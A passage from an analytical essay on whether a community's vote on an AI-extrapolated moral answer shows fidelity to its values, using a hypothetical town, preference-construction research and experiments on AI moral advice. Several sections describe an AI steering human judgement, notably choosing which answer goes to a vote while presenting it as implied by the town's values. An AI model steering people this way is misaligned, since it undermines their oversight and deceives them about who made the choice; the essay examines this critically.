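The town could tell the two men apart by testing for the abilities Hills describes. It could ask both about a related case, such as whether software trained on a dead mayor's published speeches may write a new one for the town's anniversary. Tomas could reason that people who agree to publish their own words have not agreed to have new ones attributed to them, while Karl would have to go back and ask the AI.

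Howell's characters show how this check would go wrong. A resident like Sam could argue brilliantly for either answer and then vote for whichever one the AI preferred. He would do well on the follow-up question, though his vote is worth no more than Karl's. A resident like Ursula might do badly because she can't say why the software seems an insult to the dead, even though her feeling that it is one could be exactly what the town wants to know.

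Understanding also differs from fidelity. In Hills's account, nobody can understand why a false claim is true, so a careful thinker who reaches a mistaken moral conclusion lacks this understanding. His mistake might not matter for fidelity. If he can show how the conclusion follows from his values, his approval is evidence that those values support it, even if the values are bad.

### Telling insight from mind-hacking

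This leaves Tomas's own case, in which the page persuaded him and he can explain why. Carlsmith asks how anyone could tell whether such a person has gained an insight or had his mind hacked. He raises this when discussing the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. If the idealised version has read everything, some of what it read may have changed its values, and Carlsmith asks which of these changes should count.

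Some beliefs can be checked against an independent standard. If Bob, a fiery orator, convinces you that two plus two is five, you have gone wrong, however moving his speech was. The view Carlsmith is examining allows no such check for values, because it makes the idealised person's attitudes the standard.

He considers a criterion he had discussed with Carl Shulman. It counts against a process of persuasion if the process would have worked whatever claim it was used to support. Suppose Bob could have convinced you of anything, or someone could have done so by showing you a certain pattern of pixels. Then your particular belief reflects what that person chose to convince you of.

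Carlsmith finds the criterion suggestive but inadequate, partly because it also applies to influences most people accept. Children become attached to their home town and their family, and would have become just as attached to different ones. A natural reason to distrust content-independent influence is that it doesn't reliably lead to the truth, but that reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what to value.

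The criterion also misses some influences that look dangerous. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. It works because of its content, and one couldn't substitute an arbitrary message. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. The book looks like brainwashing to her now, but after reading it she would think it had shown her a better way to live. In his similar example, people spend time in machines that produce bliss and come to regard that bliss as the highest good. They may have become addicted or discovered how good the experience is. Carlsmith doesn't think their later approval settles which happened.

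The first difficulty is less serious for ratification than for Carlsmith's question. A child's attachment to her home town can be healthy, but it is no evidence that the place is better than the next town. Likewise, if the AI could have won the same approval for answer B, the approval isn't evidence for answer A, however harmless the influence was. The town's members can also compare the answer with what they valued before they read the page, even if those values leave the question partly open. So even if the criterion is a doubtful test of whether an influence is legitimate, it may still be a good test of whether the resulting approval is informative. Karl's vote clearly fails it. Ruth's partly fails, because she would have stayed close to whichever answer she saw first. A swapped-answer test applies the same idea to groups.

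The second difficulty remains. Suppose a clerk in the town was caught last year forging signatures on property deeds. The comparison with a forged signature might now win many votes for answer A, while nothing the AI could write would win as many for answer B. The residents would be responding to the content of the page, so their approval would pass. But they might be voting out of anger at the clerk, which has nothing to do with the dead, or the scandal might have taught them why it matters who speaks for whom. Even if Tomas examined his own thinking honestly, he might not know which had moved him.

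### What the defence needs from experiments

These arguments show that a person who changes his mind after reading an AI's answer may be reflecting well, but they can't establish how often this happens, and the value of a community's approval depends on that. If the town has many more Karls than Tomases, its vote will be a weak test even though some voters reflected.

Researchers can test this defence by varying only the quality of the reasons given for the AI's answer, while keeping the answer, its stated author, and the length and fluency of the page the same. Some readers would get sound reasons, and others would get a circular argument or one that relies on a false account of how the software works. If readers are weighing the reasons, fewer should accept the answer when the reasons are bad. If acceptance hardly changes, or if readers accept a bare recommendation as often as a reasoned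 one, most of them are probably deferring or anchoring.

Approval can test fidelity only if residents judge more than whether an argument is well made. An AI could argue clearly and validly for answer A from the premise that personal autonomy outweighs every family tie, which the town has never believed. Residents who accept any well-made argument would accept this one too. The defence therefore works only if people check whether they hold an argument's premises, and reject a skilful argument from someone else's values more often than a plain one from their own.

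## The view that there was no earlier answer to be faithful to

The sceptic and the defender both assume that the town's values already favour one answer, and they disagree about whether a vote can confirm that the AI has found it. A third view is that no such answer existed. Before the widow's son made his suggestion, nobody in the town had thought about whether software may speak for the dead, so there was no judgement for the AI's page to distort. Residents form one when somebody asks them, based on whatever the question brings to mind. Ruth stayed close to the first answer she read, but she had no earlier opinion for it to change.

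People who hold this view have to show that the residents had no opinion, and also argue that the town's values don't lead to one answer, however carefully the residents work through them. The second step is needed because values can support an answer that nobody has given yet, just as the rules of arithmetic support an answer to a sum nobody has done.

### How asking can produce a preference

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, and another calls them as they are. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." After reviewing more than two decades of experiments, Slovic sides with the third umpire, at least for choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

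In one experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to people in a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet in one pair gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Each person chose between the bets and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

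A likely explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so a possible win of 79 chips raises the price. When they choose between bets, they pay more attention to their chance of winning.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They listed thirteen possible flaws and designed an experiment to address them, but people still reversed their preferences. Later researchers eliminated the reversals only in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent. The town has nothing like this to correct inconsistencies in its views about the dead.

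Public policy questions produce the same pattern. In another study that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have picked that programme. In a third study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Choosing may prompt people to look for reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler, whereas naming a price reminds them what computers cost.

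Nothing in the results favours choosing over pricing as the way to find out what people really want, so Slovic declines to call the price a mistake. The third view applies the same reasoning to the exposure effect in the town. The sceptic treats the 45 in 100 who would accept answer A after thinking alone as the town's real view, and the 25 added by the AI's page as distortion. On the third view, thinking alone is just another way of constructing an answer, so the 25 points are the difference between two methods, neither of which is the correct one.

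However, the experiments used options that were hard to rank, because each was better in one respect and worse in another. If the riskier bet had paid 10 chips instead of 79, hardly anyone would have priced it higher. The experiments show that the way people are asked can affect which of two close options they prefer, which is a much weaker claim than that people have no values until somebody asks.

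### Opinions about laws that don't exist

Survey researchers can ensure that people have no earlier opinion by asking about something they have just invented. The political scientist George Bishop asked people whether to repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of such research, reports that 33% of the Cincinnati-area sample in a 1980 study by Bishop and colleagues took a side on an invented law. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions". The University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a notice about a magazine story that recalled his survey, attributes them to social pressure. When interviewers began by offering people the chance to say they had no opinion, the share taking a side fell to about one in ten.

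Sturgis and Smith's *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) applied the method in Britain. Interviewers asked some people about a Monetary Control Bill and others about an Agricultural Trade Bill, both invented. Fifteen percent took a side on the first and 11% on the second. Another fifth to a quarter said they neither supported nor opposed the bill, possibly to avoid admitting they had never heard of it. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to take a side. This could matter for ratification, since the residents who turn out to vote on the AI's answer will probably be the interested ones.

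These people were not answering at random. Labour supporters were more likely than others to back the trade bill, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that they took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which was in the news at the time. Tom Smith suggests that many Americans reasoned in a similar way about a Monetary Control Act, a real but very obscure law:

1. I support programmes to curb inflation.
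2. The Monetary Control Act is a programme to curb inflation.
3. So I support the Monetary Control Act.

Step 1 was a genuine opinion. Step 2 was a wrong guess from the name, because the act dealt with bank regulation.

The argument for answer A has the same form. Nobody should speak for another adult without permission, the software speaks for the dead man, and so it needs his permission. The town has long held the first premise, but it took the second from the AI's page. Anyone could have corrected the mistake about the Monetary Control Act by reading the Act, but no document settles whether software speaks for a man or merely preserves his words. If the AI had described the software as preserving his words, the town's customs about letters would have led to answer B.

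People may also take very little care over such reasoning. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, asked 1,288 members of a German online panel for their opinions of 14 organisations, six of them invented. Only half the participants saw a "don't know" button.

| Invented body | Gave an opinion, no button | Gave an opinion, with button |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Court | about 85% | about 63% |
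| Herbert Schmaar Foundation | about 40% | about 8% |

Participants evidently used the names as clues, since the foundation's name doesn't indicate what it does. But they answered in only about three seconds on average, and were more likely to give an opinion when they answered quickly. Andersen and colleagues conclude that people mostly relied on an obvious cue without thinking it through. However, the effect of speed was small, and so few people answered slowly that the study can't show much about those who stop to think.

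The townspeople are better placed than these respondents, because the software exists and they can learn from the AI's page what it does. The surveys show only that a person can sincerely take a side without already having a view.

### Why reflection may not supply the missing answer

A believer in fidelity can accept all of this and still say that the faithful answer is the one residents would reach if they reflected properly. Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise a person's values, that they may give different results, and that nothing independent of them determines which one to use.

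He imagines a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed while checking that the goal had not changed. But they wouldn't need to idealise the robot to find out what it values, because they could read its goal. People's values aren't written down in one place like this. Idealisation is supposed to turn a jumble of beliefs, habits and feelings into a consistent set of values, so nobody can check the result against a set that was there from the start.

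Defining the right answer as whatever people would accept if they were fully informed may not settle which procedure to use, because, as Carlsmith points out, the order in which people learn things may affect where they end up. The residents might settle on answer A if they spent a month studying impersonation and forgery before turning to letters and portraits, but on answer B if they covered the same material starting with the letters. Knowing every fact about the software also wouldn't tell them how to weigh a dead man's consent against his family's authority.

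Another possibility is to use whatever procedure the residents favour. But they may disagree about that too, and telling them to settle it by the best procedure would be like telling a club divided over voting systems to vote using the best one. Relying on their preferred procedure would also mean that they couldn't be wrong about it. Yet a resident who found that her preferred way of reflecting would make her give up something she cherished could reasonably decide to reflect differently.

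Asking which procedure people would choose once idealised is circular, because one first has to decide how to idealise them. One could accept any procedure that people would endorse after going through it, but Carlsmith thinks this test is much too easy to pass. If he could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips, he could probably also make you endorse having been brainwashed.

These arguments leave open whether reflection would lead to one answer or several. Carlsmith allows that a wide range of procedures might converge. If nearly all of them led the town to answer A, it would be reasonable to call A the faithful answer, even without a theory of which procedure is best. The objection is that nobody is justified in assuming convergence in advance, and it seems unlikely for the town's question because so much depends on which comparison people consider first.

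Carlsmith concludes that people have to create their values to some extent, and that a hypothetical wiser self has authority over them only if they choose to give it that authority. If he is right, the town's vote may be more like a decision than a measurement.

### Measuring a view and authorising one

Ratification can be used to measure what a community's values imply. It can also authorise an answer, which means making it the community's own by adopting it. When parents name a baby, the name becomes hers because they chose it, and there was no earlier name for them to get right. If the town had no earlier answer, its vote can't have measured one, but the town could still adopt answer A in this way.

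Some researchers have already recommended a change of this kind. Economists often ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or improve the air, and treat the replies as values people already held. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the designers of these surveys think of themselves as architects, not archaeologists, and help people break a complicated question into parts and build an answer they could defend.

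Some kinds of influence are less troubling when a vote authorises an answer. Tomas got his comparison with a forged signature from the AI, which makes it hard to say what his vote measures, but people often adopt good ideas that others suggest. Parents who take a name from the first page of a book have still named their child, and Ruth's vote likewise counts even though she would have voted differently if she had read answer B first.

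This view is a bigger problem for Karl, who voted yes because he thought the AI knew what the town's values implied. If those values didn't imply either answer, there was nothing for the AI to know, and he deferred to it on a question that expertise couldn't settle. He could have knowingly let the AI choose for him, as people let a friend choose the wine, but that isn't what he thought he was doing.

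Medicine has a similar difficulty. Under shared decision-making, the doctor supplies information and the patient decides what matters to her. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose argument Slovic reports, objects that this division breaks down if the patient forms her preferences while the doctor explains and frames the options. The doctor then helps shape them, whether or not he means to. MacLean thinks the doctor should do this consciously, without dominating the patient, and that consent would have to involve much more back and forth than it usually does. He offers no simple rules for this. People who read a single page and then vote yes or no get less discussion than most patients have with their doctor.

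### Who chooses the answer to put to the vote

Suppose the town's values permit both answer A and answer B, and the AI picks A and puts it to the vote. Of every 100 residents, 40 would accept either answer, 30 would accept only A, 20 would accept only B, and 10 would accept neither.

| Answer on the ballot | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 |
| B | 60 | 40 |

Either answer would pass comfortably, so the AI has decided which one becomes the town's rule. The 70 votes for answer A don't show that the town likes it better. If fewer than 15 of the 40 flexible residents would pick A over B, B would win a direct vote.

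An AI that shows the town only the draft most likely to pass risks showing it an unfaithful one. Here both answers are permissible, but the AI still has considerable power, because A and B give opposite results for nearly every family that will ask.

The result of a no vote also matters. Until the town makes a rule, the son can bring the software to the table if his family agrees, which is roughly what would happen under answer B. If the AI proposes A, the town can choose between A and the status quo. But if it proposes B, a no vote leads to much the same arrangement without the town's approval, and the 30 residents who would accept only A can't vote for it.

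A longer list of permissible answers gives the AI more power. Suppose the town can choose whether to require consent, whether to let the software vote in family decisions or only advise, and whether to limit the software's use to the first year after a death. That makes eight possible rules. By Yudkowsky's way of counting influence, choosing one of the eight takes 3 bits. The residents' yes or no is worth at most 1 bit, and less if everyone knew the answer would pass.

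The choice also affects later questions. Once the town has adopted answer A, it becomes part of the record from which the AI works. If somebody then asks whether software may imitate a dead singer at a concert, the AI can cite the town's own rule about consent. If the town had adopted B, the AI could cite the rule that families decide. Each later answer might follow faithfully from the record, but the record would rest on a choice that the AI made. (Psychologists call a similar pattern in individuals, where consistent answers grow up around an arbitrary first one, coherent arbitrariness.)

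The town's approval can still count for something, because people often make binding decisions about proposals they didn't write. A parliament can pass a bill drafted by civil servants, and a tenant who signs the only lease on offer still owes the rent. But members of parliament know that somebody chose what to put in the bill, and they can usually amend it. The town voted on a page that presented answer A as what its values imply. If B was equally permissible, that description was false, and it hid the choice that the vote was supposed to authorise. The town's approval would carry more authority if the AI had said that the town's values left the matter open, and if residents could have asked for B instead.

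### What the town's values still rule out

The town's question is not completely open, although the argument so far has treated it that way. Smith gives the example of a free-market conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing the current figure. He needs no stored opinion about the figure because he objects to minimum wages in principle. Phil Swatton similarly writes that people often make up their answers to political surveys on the spot, but that those answers partly reflect a disposition they already had.

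The town's beliefs about wills and consent constrain the answer in the same way. A careless AI might propose a broader version of answer B, in which the family always decides, even if the dead man's will forbade the software. The table compares this version with the two original answers in cases where the family wants to use the software.

| What the dead man said | Answer A | Answer B | Broader B | What the town's settled views imply |
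|---|---|---|---|---|
| His will permits it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| His will forbids it | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Nothing | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Open |

The broader version is unfaithful because it lets the family override a will. This is true even if no resident has ever thought about such software. The town's values therefore determine what counts as faithful in two of the three cases and leave the last one open. Carlsmith expects something similar for individuals. He doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, even if they disagreed about much else.

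The boundary isn't perfectly sharp, because reflection can lead people to revise a settled view. The town might conceivably decide that wills shouldn't govern software at all. But that would mean giving up something residents have believed for generations, and an AI that proposed it should say so rather than present it as a consequence of what they already think.

Partial determinacy brings back part of the sceptic's problem. Approval could still test whether an answer falls within the limits set by the town's values, and on that question the AI's page can mislead people in the ordinary sense. If a moving passage about a grieving family persuaded residents to accept the broader version of B, they would be mistaken by their own standards. The attentive town, which rejects most unfaithful answers, could be fairly confident that an answer it had approved was within the limits, but it would have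 learned nothing about whether to prefer A or B.

The AI also has to judge where those limits lie, and it could get this wrong. It might treat an open question as settled, in which case it would make the town's choice for it and call the result an extrapolation. It might also treat a settled question as open, and could then offer an answer that the town's values forbid and describe the vote as a free decision.

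## How far an AI's answer moves moral judgements

The sceptic's case against ratification depends on the factual claim that reading an AI's answer makes people more likely to accept it even when their own values don't support it. Since 2020, researchers have run experiments that come fairly close to testing this. In several, they randomly assigned the answer each person saw, so it had no connection with that person's values. People's judgements usually moved towards that answer, though in some experiments they hardly moved.

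### How an anchor works

An AI's answer could move people's moral judgements through anchoring, even if it came with no good argument and they did not trust the AI. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The participants first watched a wheel of fortune stop at an irrelevant number and said whether the true percentage was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

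Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the number they have seen and adjust it too little. On one later account, someone who starts at 65% moves down only until she reaches a figure that seems plausible, so she stops near the top of the range she would accept. Other psychologists have proposed that the anchor affects what people remember. On this view, someone deciding whether the answer could be as high as 65% tries to think of African countries, and those countries are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate.

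In most anchoring experiments, people give numbers, which they can adjust by degrees. A moral verdict is usually yes or no, so it can't be adjusted slightly. People can still adjust the details, as Ruth did when she kept the rule about consent but allowed a widow some leeway. Selective recall applies to verdicts more easily than adjustment does. A resident who reads answer A may think of forged signatures, while answer B would remind her of letters and funerals.

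The experiments on moral advice can't isolate this mechanism. Their participants read a recommendation from a named source, often with reasons, so any change in their judgements could also come from persuasion or deference.

### Opposite answers to the same dilemma

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind. They then showed one of the six answers to each of 1,851 US residents and asked them to judge one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a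 large stranger onto the track.

This was a swapped-answer test, though it tested individuals and used a familiar question. In both dilemmas, people were more likely to approve of the sacrifice if they had read an argument for it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. Because the texts were assigned at random, some people must have reached a different verdict than they would have after reading the opposite text. The advice moved participants by about the same amount whether they were told it came from a chatbot or from "a moral advisor".

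However, these results describe attentive readers. As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The other 59% probably took in less of the advice, so it may have moved them less. Because the check came after participants had read the advice, it could also have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

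The experiment also had no group that judged the dilemmas without advice. If an argument for the sacrifice raises approval by 10 points and an argument against it lowers approval by 20, the two groups will end up 30 points apart. They will end up just as far apart if the first argument raises approval by 30 points and the second has no effect. A swapped-answer test therefore measures the combined effect of the two answers, but not the exposure effect of either one.

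### Whether people notice the influence

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, and 80% said yes. Many of them may have been right, since most people don't change their minds after reading a paragraph. But the verdicts participants said they would have given still differed according to the advice they had read. The difference was at least as large as in their actual verdicts, except when the bridge advice came from the "moral advisor". If participants could accurately discount the advice, their hypothetical verdicts should have been about the same whichever text they had read.

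Participants thought other people were easier to influence than themselves. Only 67% said the others would have reached the same verdict without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

This means the town can't measure the exposure effect by showing everybody the AI's page, holding the vote, and then asking residents what they would have said if they had never read it. If the residents are like these participants, many who took their view from the page will sincerely report that they already held it. Tomas, for example, might well say that he had always thought of the software as a kind of forgery.

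### Dilemmas on which people already lean one way

A study from Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), supplied the missing comparison by first asking 111 people for their verdicts without any advice. Of these, 50.5% thought it right to pull the lever in the switch dilemma, and 22.5% thought it right to push the stranger off the bridge. Another 1,814 people each read advice on one of four problems, including these two dilemmas. All the advice came from GPT-4, but half of these readers thought an expert had written it.

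In the switch dilemma, people's judgements moved in whichever direction the advice pointed, but the advice made no detectable difference in the bridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may have little effect on a judgement that comes from a strong negative feeling, such as horror at pushing someone to their death.

This result is hard to reconcile with the reversed majority in the American experiment. One possible reason is that Ikeda's analysis included people who had barely read the advice. Each group also had only about 110 people, enough to detect a large shift but not a modest one. The people who saw no advice had answered a separate survey some weeks earlier, so they may have differed somewhat from those who saw it.

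If Ikeda's result holds, it weakens the case for ratification, because an AI's answer would have the most influence on questions where the community doesn't already lean one way. But the town might be evenly split because half of it firmly supports each answer, in which case a page of reasons would move few people, or because hardly anyone has a firm view, in which case almost everybody could be moved. The software question looks more like the second case.

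### Telling people what they value

Ratification differs from ordinary advice because the AI presents its answer as what the community's own values imply. A resident might accept that description of her values and vote accordingly. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested a crude version of this by giving people descriptions of what they cared about that supposedly came from an AI but were random.

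In the first of three studies, 91 people made ten choices about who should get a donated kidney. One patient would live for 20 years and had no dependants, while the other would live for less time but had four dependent children. Participants then read that "according to our AI model" they cared a lot about life expectancy, or about dependants, and made the same ten choices again. The description had no detectable effect.

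In the second study, with 322 people, the researchers gave participants the description, supposedly based on a questionnaire, before they made any choices. In the third, with 369 people, the researchers attributed some of the descriptions to a test by "expert psychologists" instead. The table shows the average share of choices that favoured the patient who would live longer.

| What participants learned about themselves | Study 2, from AI | Study 3, from AI | Study 3, from psychologists |
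|---|---|---|---|
| They cared more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| They cared more about dependants | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Nothing (control group) | 45% | 40% | 40% |

The clearest effect was the 20-point rise when psychologists supposedly said that people cared about life expectancy. When the same description came from an AI, the rise was 11 points in the second study, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 5 points in the third, well short of it. The two control groups, which saw no description, also differed by 5 points. Telling people that they cared about dependants had no clear effect in any study.

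Chan and colleagues suggest that participants in the first study may have settled on a rule during their first ten choices, which made them harder to influence. The choices were also simpler in that study, so the order may not be why they were harder to influence.

Some participants in the second study had to say whether they agreed with the description before they chose. Among the 67 who were told that they cared more about dependants, the 46 who agreed favoured the longer-lived patient in 34% of their choices, and the 21 who disagreed favoured that patient in 81%. A supporter of ratification could take this as a sign that people know when an AI has got their values wrong, but saying "I disagree" may also have prompted participants to choose against the description. Chan and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

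In a later master's thesis from Hong Kong, *Study of AI-generated assessment in moral decision-making*, Liang (2024) gave 191 Chinese participants a set of moral dilemmas. The next day they received a groundless assessment, from either an AI or a psychologist, that hinted at utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. They then answered another set of dilemmas. As one would expect, their answers changed more on questions where moral intuitions were weak. But participants moved away from the assessment and became more deontological, relying more on rules that hold whatever the consequences.

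Perhaps the participants disliked the description and reacted against it. But they all received an assessment pointing the same way, so differences between the two sets of dilemmas could also explain the shift. Liang found no significant difference between the AI and the psychologist, unlike Chan and colleagues. Together, the two papers give little support to the idea that people simply adopt an AI's description of their values. But a single sentence with no argument is much weaker than the page the town would read.

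### Arguing against a judgement people have already made

Arguing with people is a stronger intervention. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, interviewed 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over in Japan. Participants rated the sacrifice in the switch and bridge dilemmas on a six-point scale from "definitely inappropriate" to "definitely appropriate". The experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video in which ChatGPT appeared to type out an argument against it. Participants read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again.

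In the switch dilemma, 32% of participants reversed their verdicts, crossing from one side of the scale to the other, and in the bridge dilemma 37% did. The counterargument opposed whatever each person had said, so it pushed people with different views in different directions. Older participants reversed their verdicts more often than younger ones (39% compared with 23% in the switch dilemma, and 41% compared with 32% in the bridge dilemma), but this difference could have been due to chance.

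No group answered twice without an argument in between. Some people would have changed their answers anyway, although one in three seems too many to explain that way. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with Reddit dilemmas, only about 5% of control-group judgements weakened between the two rounds, and that figure includes cases where people only became less confident. A more serious problem is that when an experimenter repeats a participant's answer and then plays a case against it, the participant may take this as a hint that the answer was wrong. Afterwards, the experimenter had to explain that the AI had not found the participant's judgement incorrect.

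In both dilemmas, people who found the question difficult were more likely to reverse their verdicts. In the switch dilemma, people who had been less confident were also more likely to do so. If this carries over to the town, reversals could be common there, because nobody has thought about the software before and most residents will probably find the question hard.

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss 20 dilemmas at length with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. Participants then gave their own verdict on each dilemma. In half the dilemmas, causing harm would produce a better result overall, and in the other half it wouldn't. Someone who rejects the harm in both kinds is probably following a rule, while someone who rejects it only when it wouldn't improve the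 result is weighing consequences. The researchers could therefore score each tendency separately.

In a study of 274 Americans, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on following rules than people who had judged the dilemmas alone. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group scored higher than about 78% of those who judged alone. The other chatbot raised people's scores for weighing consequences by 0.67 standard deviations. These are large effects for a single session, but each participant had 20 conversations in that session, while the town would have only one page.

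The same participants then said how they would vote on 11 new local policies that the chatbots hadn't mentioned, such as compulsory organ donation and wider government surveillance. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people less likely to vote for each of the 11 by making them more attached to rules. They found no such effect for the other chatbot. This estimate is less secure than the results on the dilemmas. Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but who became more attached to rules wasn't random, and people who care about rules may dislike new policies for other reasons.

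If the finding is right, an AI's answer could change the standard by which people judge it. Suppose the page on answer A makes residents care more about consent in general. If the town later checks the answer against its values, the answer will fit them better than it would have a week earlier. Residents will also be more likely to demand consent when somebody asks about the dead singer, even if the AI has nothing to do with that question.

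### One AI against six people

The shift might seem less worrying if an AI influenced people much less than their neighbours do. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* compared the two influences using a design from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who studied whether people would go along with a majority that was plainly wrong. Some of the 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas with no outside influence. Others heard answers on a video call from six people who were secretly following a script. The rest heard answers from an "AI", actually recordings in a robotic voice, which either gave only its answer or added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answer went against what most people would think right.

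Participants conformed about as much to the AI that gave reasons as to the six people, and much less to the AI that gave only answers. But each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the six people and the AI that gave reasons. It is also unclear what the conformity score measures. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* defines it as distance from reference answers taken from the uninfluenced group, and treats a small distance as conformity. But the scripted answers were meant to oppose that group's answers, so on this definition a small distance would show independence. The researchers may have measured distance from the scripted answers instead.

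Participants also wrote down each answer privately after saying it aloud. The spoken and written answers differed 56% of the time in the group that heard six people, but only 2.6% of the time in the group that heard an AI give reasons. People who went along with a human majority were often just avoiding embarrassment, and a secret ballot would let them vote as they really thought. It wouldn't change the votes of people who had come to agree with an AI.

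### Distrusting an adviser and moving towards it anyway

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions. Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies, with 2,604 participants in all, and found a similar aversion to AI systems that only give moral advice (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*). Their paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), also reports that people distrust advisers who reason in a utilitarian way and expect an AI to reason that way.

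*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but they still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

This is less odd than it sounds, because a little trust can be enough to change a close verdict. Advice research suggests that people typically give another person's opinion a weight of 20% to 30% when they form their own, as Tamura and colleagues note. Suppose a resident's support for answer A is $s$ on a scale from 0 to 100, and she votes yes if it ends up above 50. The page makes a strong case, worth 90 on the same scale, and she gives it a weight of $w$. Her support after reading is

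$$s' = (1-w)s + 90w$$

If a resident trusts the adviser enough to give its answer a weight of 30%, she will vote yes if she started above about 33. If she is warier because the adviser is an AI, and gives its answer 20%, she will vote yes only if she started above 40. Her distrust therefore changes her vote only if she started between about 33 and 40. Residents who started between 40 and 50 would have voted no without the page but will vote yes after reading it, whichever adviser wrote it.

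Some kinds of influence don't require trust. The wheel of fortune moved people's estimates although they had no reason to trust it. Someone who dislikes taking moral advice from software may still keep thinking about a forged signature after reading about it in the software's answer. Also, people asked whether they trust AI advisers are judging a type of source, whereas people reading a page are mostly judging its content. This could explain why the chatbot label made so little difference to Krügel and colleagues' participants.

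Ikeda and Tamura and colleagues both found that general trust in AI didn't predict who changed their mind. Ikeda's evidence is weak, because he counted people as changed only if they said they would have answered differently without the advice, and people are bad at judging that. Tamura and colleagues' evidence is stronger, because they recorded each person's verdict before and after the counterargument.

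A town therefore can't assume that suspicion of AI will protect its residents from an AI's influence. Suspicion may protect them better when the AI gives no reasons. Participants largely disregarded the recorded AI in that case, and one called it "a soulless machine".

### How far the experiments resemble a real vote

None of these experiments tested ratification itself. Nearly all of them used trolley problems, choices between patients or similar dilemmas, which many participants have probably seen before. People who already know the arguments on both sides should be harder to move than people facing a new question. Some experiments used no real AI system, and the rest used systems from between 2022 and 2024. Newer models may produce better arguments. For both reasons, the experiments could underestimate the effect on the town.

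Other differences could make the experiments overestimate how far the AI's answer will move the townspeople. Participants usually had a few minutes, nothing at stake, and nobody to talk to. The townspeople will have to live with their rule, and they can argue about it for weeks before they vote. Somebody may point out at a meeting that the software is also like a bundle of letters, a comparison that isn't on the AI's page. But discussion could also spread the AI's own comparison to people who never read the page.

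The most important gap in these experiments is that none of the answers was extrapolated from the participants' own values. Chan and colleagues came closest by telling people what they valued, but their descriptions were random. The experiments support the sceptic's claim that seeing an answer can make people more likely to accept it, even if their values don't favour it. They don't show whether an answer faithful to people's values would gain more acceptance this way than an unfaithful one, and the value of the town's approval as evidence depends on that difference.

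Researchers could measure how far an AI's answer moves moral judgements by collecting the judgements of two communities that disagree and having an AI extrapolate an answer to a new question from each. They would then show each person one of the two answers, chosen at random, and describe it as what that person's own community values. If people accepted the other community's answer nearly as often as their own community's, their approval would be very weak evidence that an answer is faithful to their community's values.

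## Whether people follow the reasons or only the recommendation

An AI's page contains a recommendation and the reasons for it, and either could change people's moral judgements. If residents respond to the reasons, as Tomas did, their vote could still separate good answers from bad ones, and the defender of ratification can describe the change as reflection. If the recommendation alone would have changed their judgements just as much, most of them are closer to Karl, whose approval is poor evidence of fidelity.

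### Three experiments with everyday dilemmas

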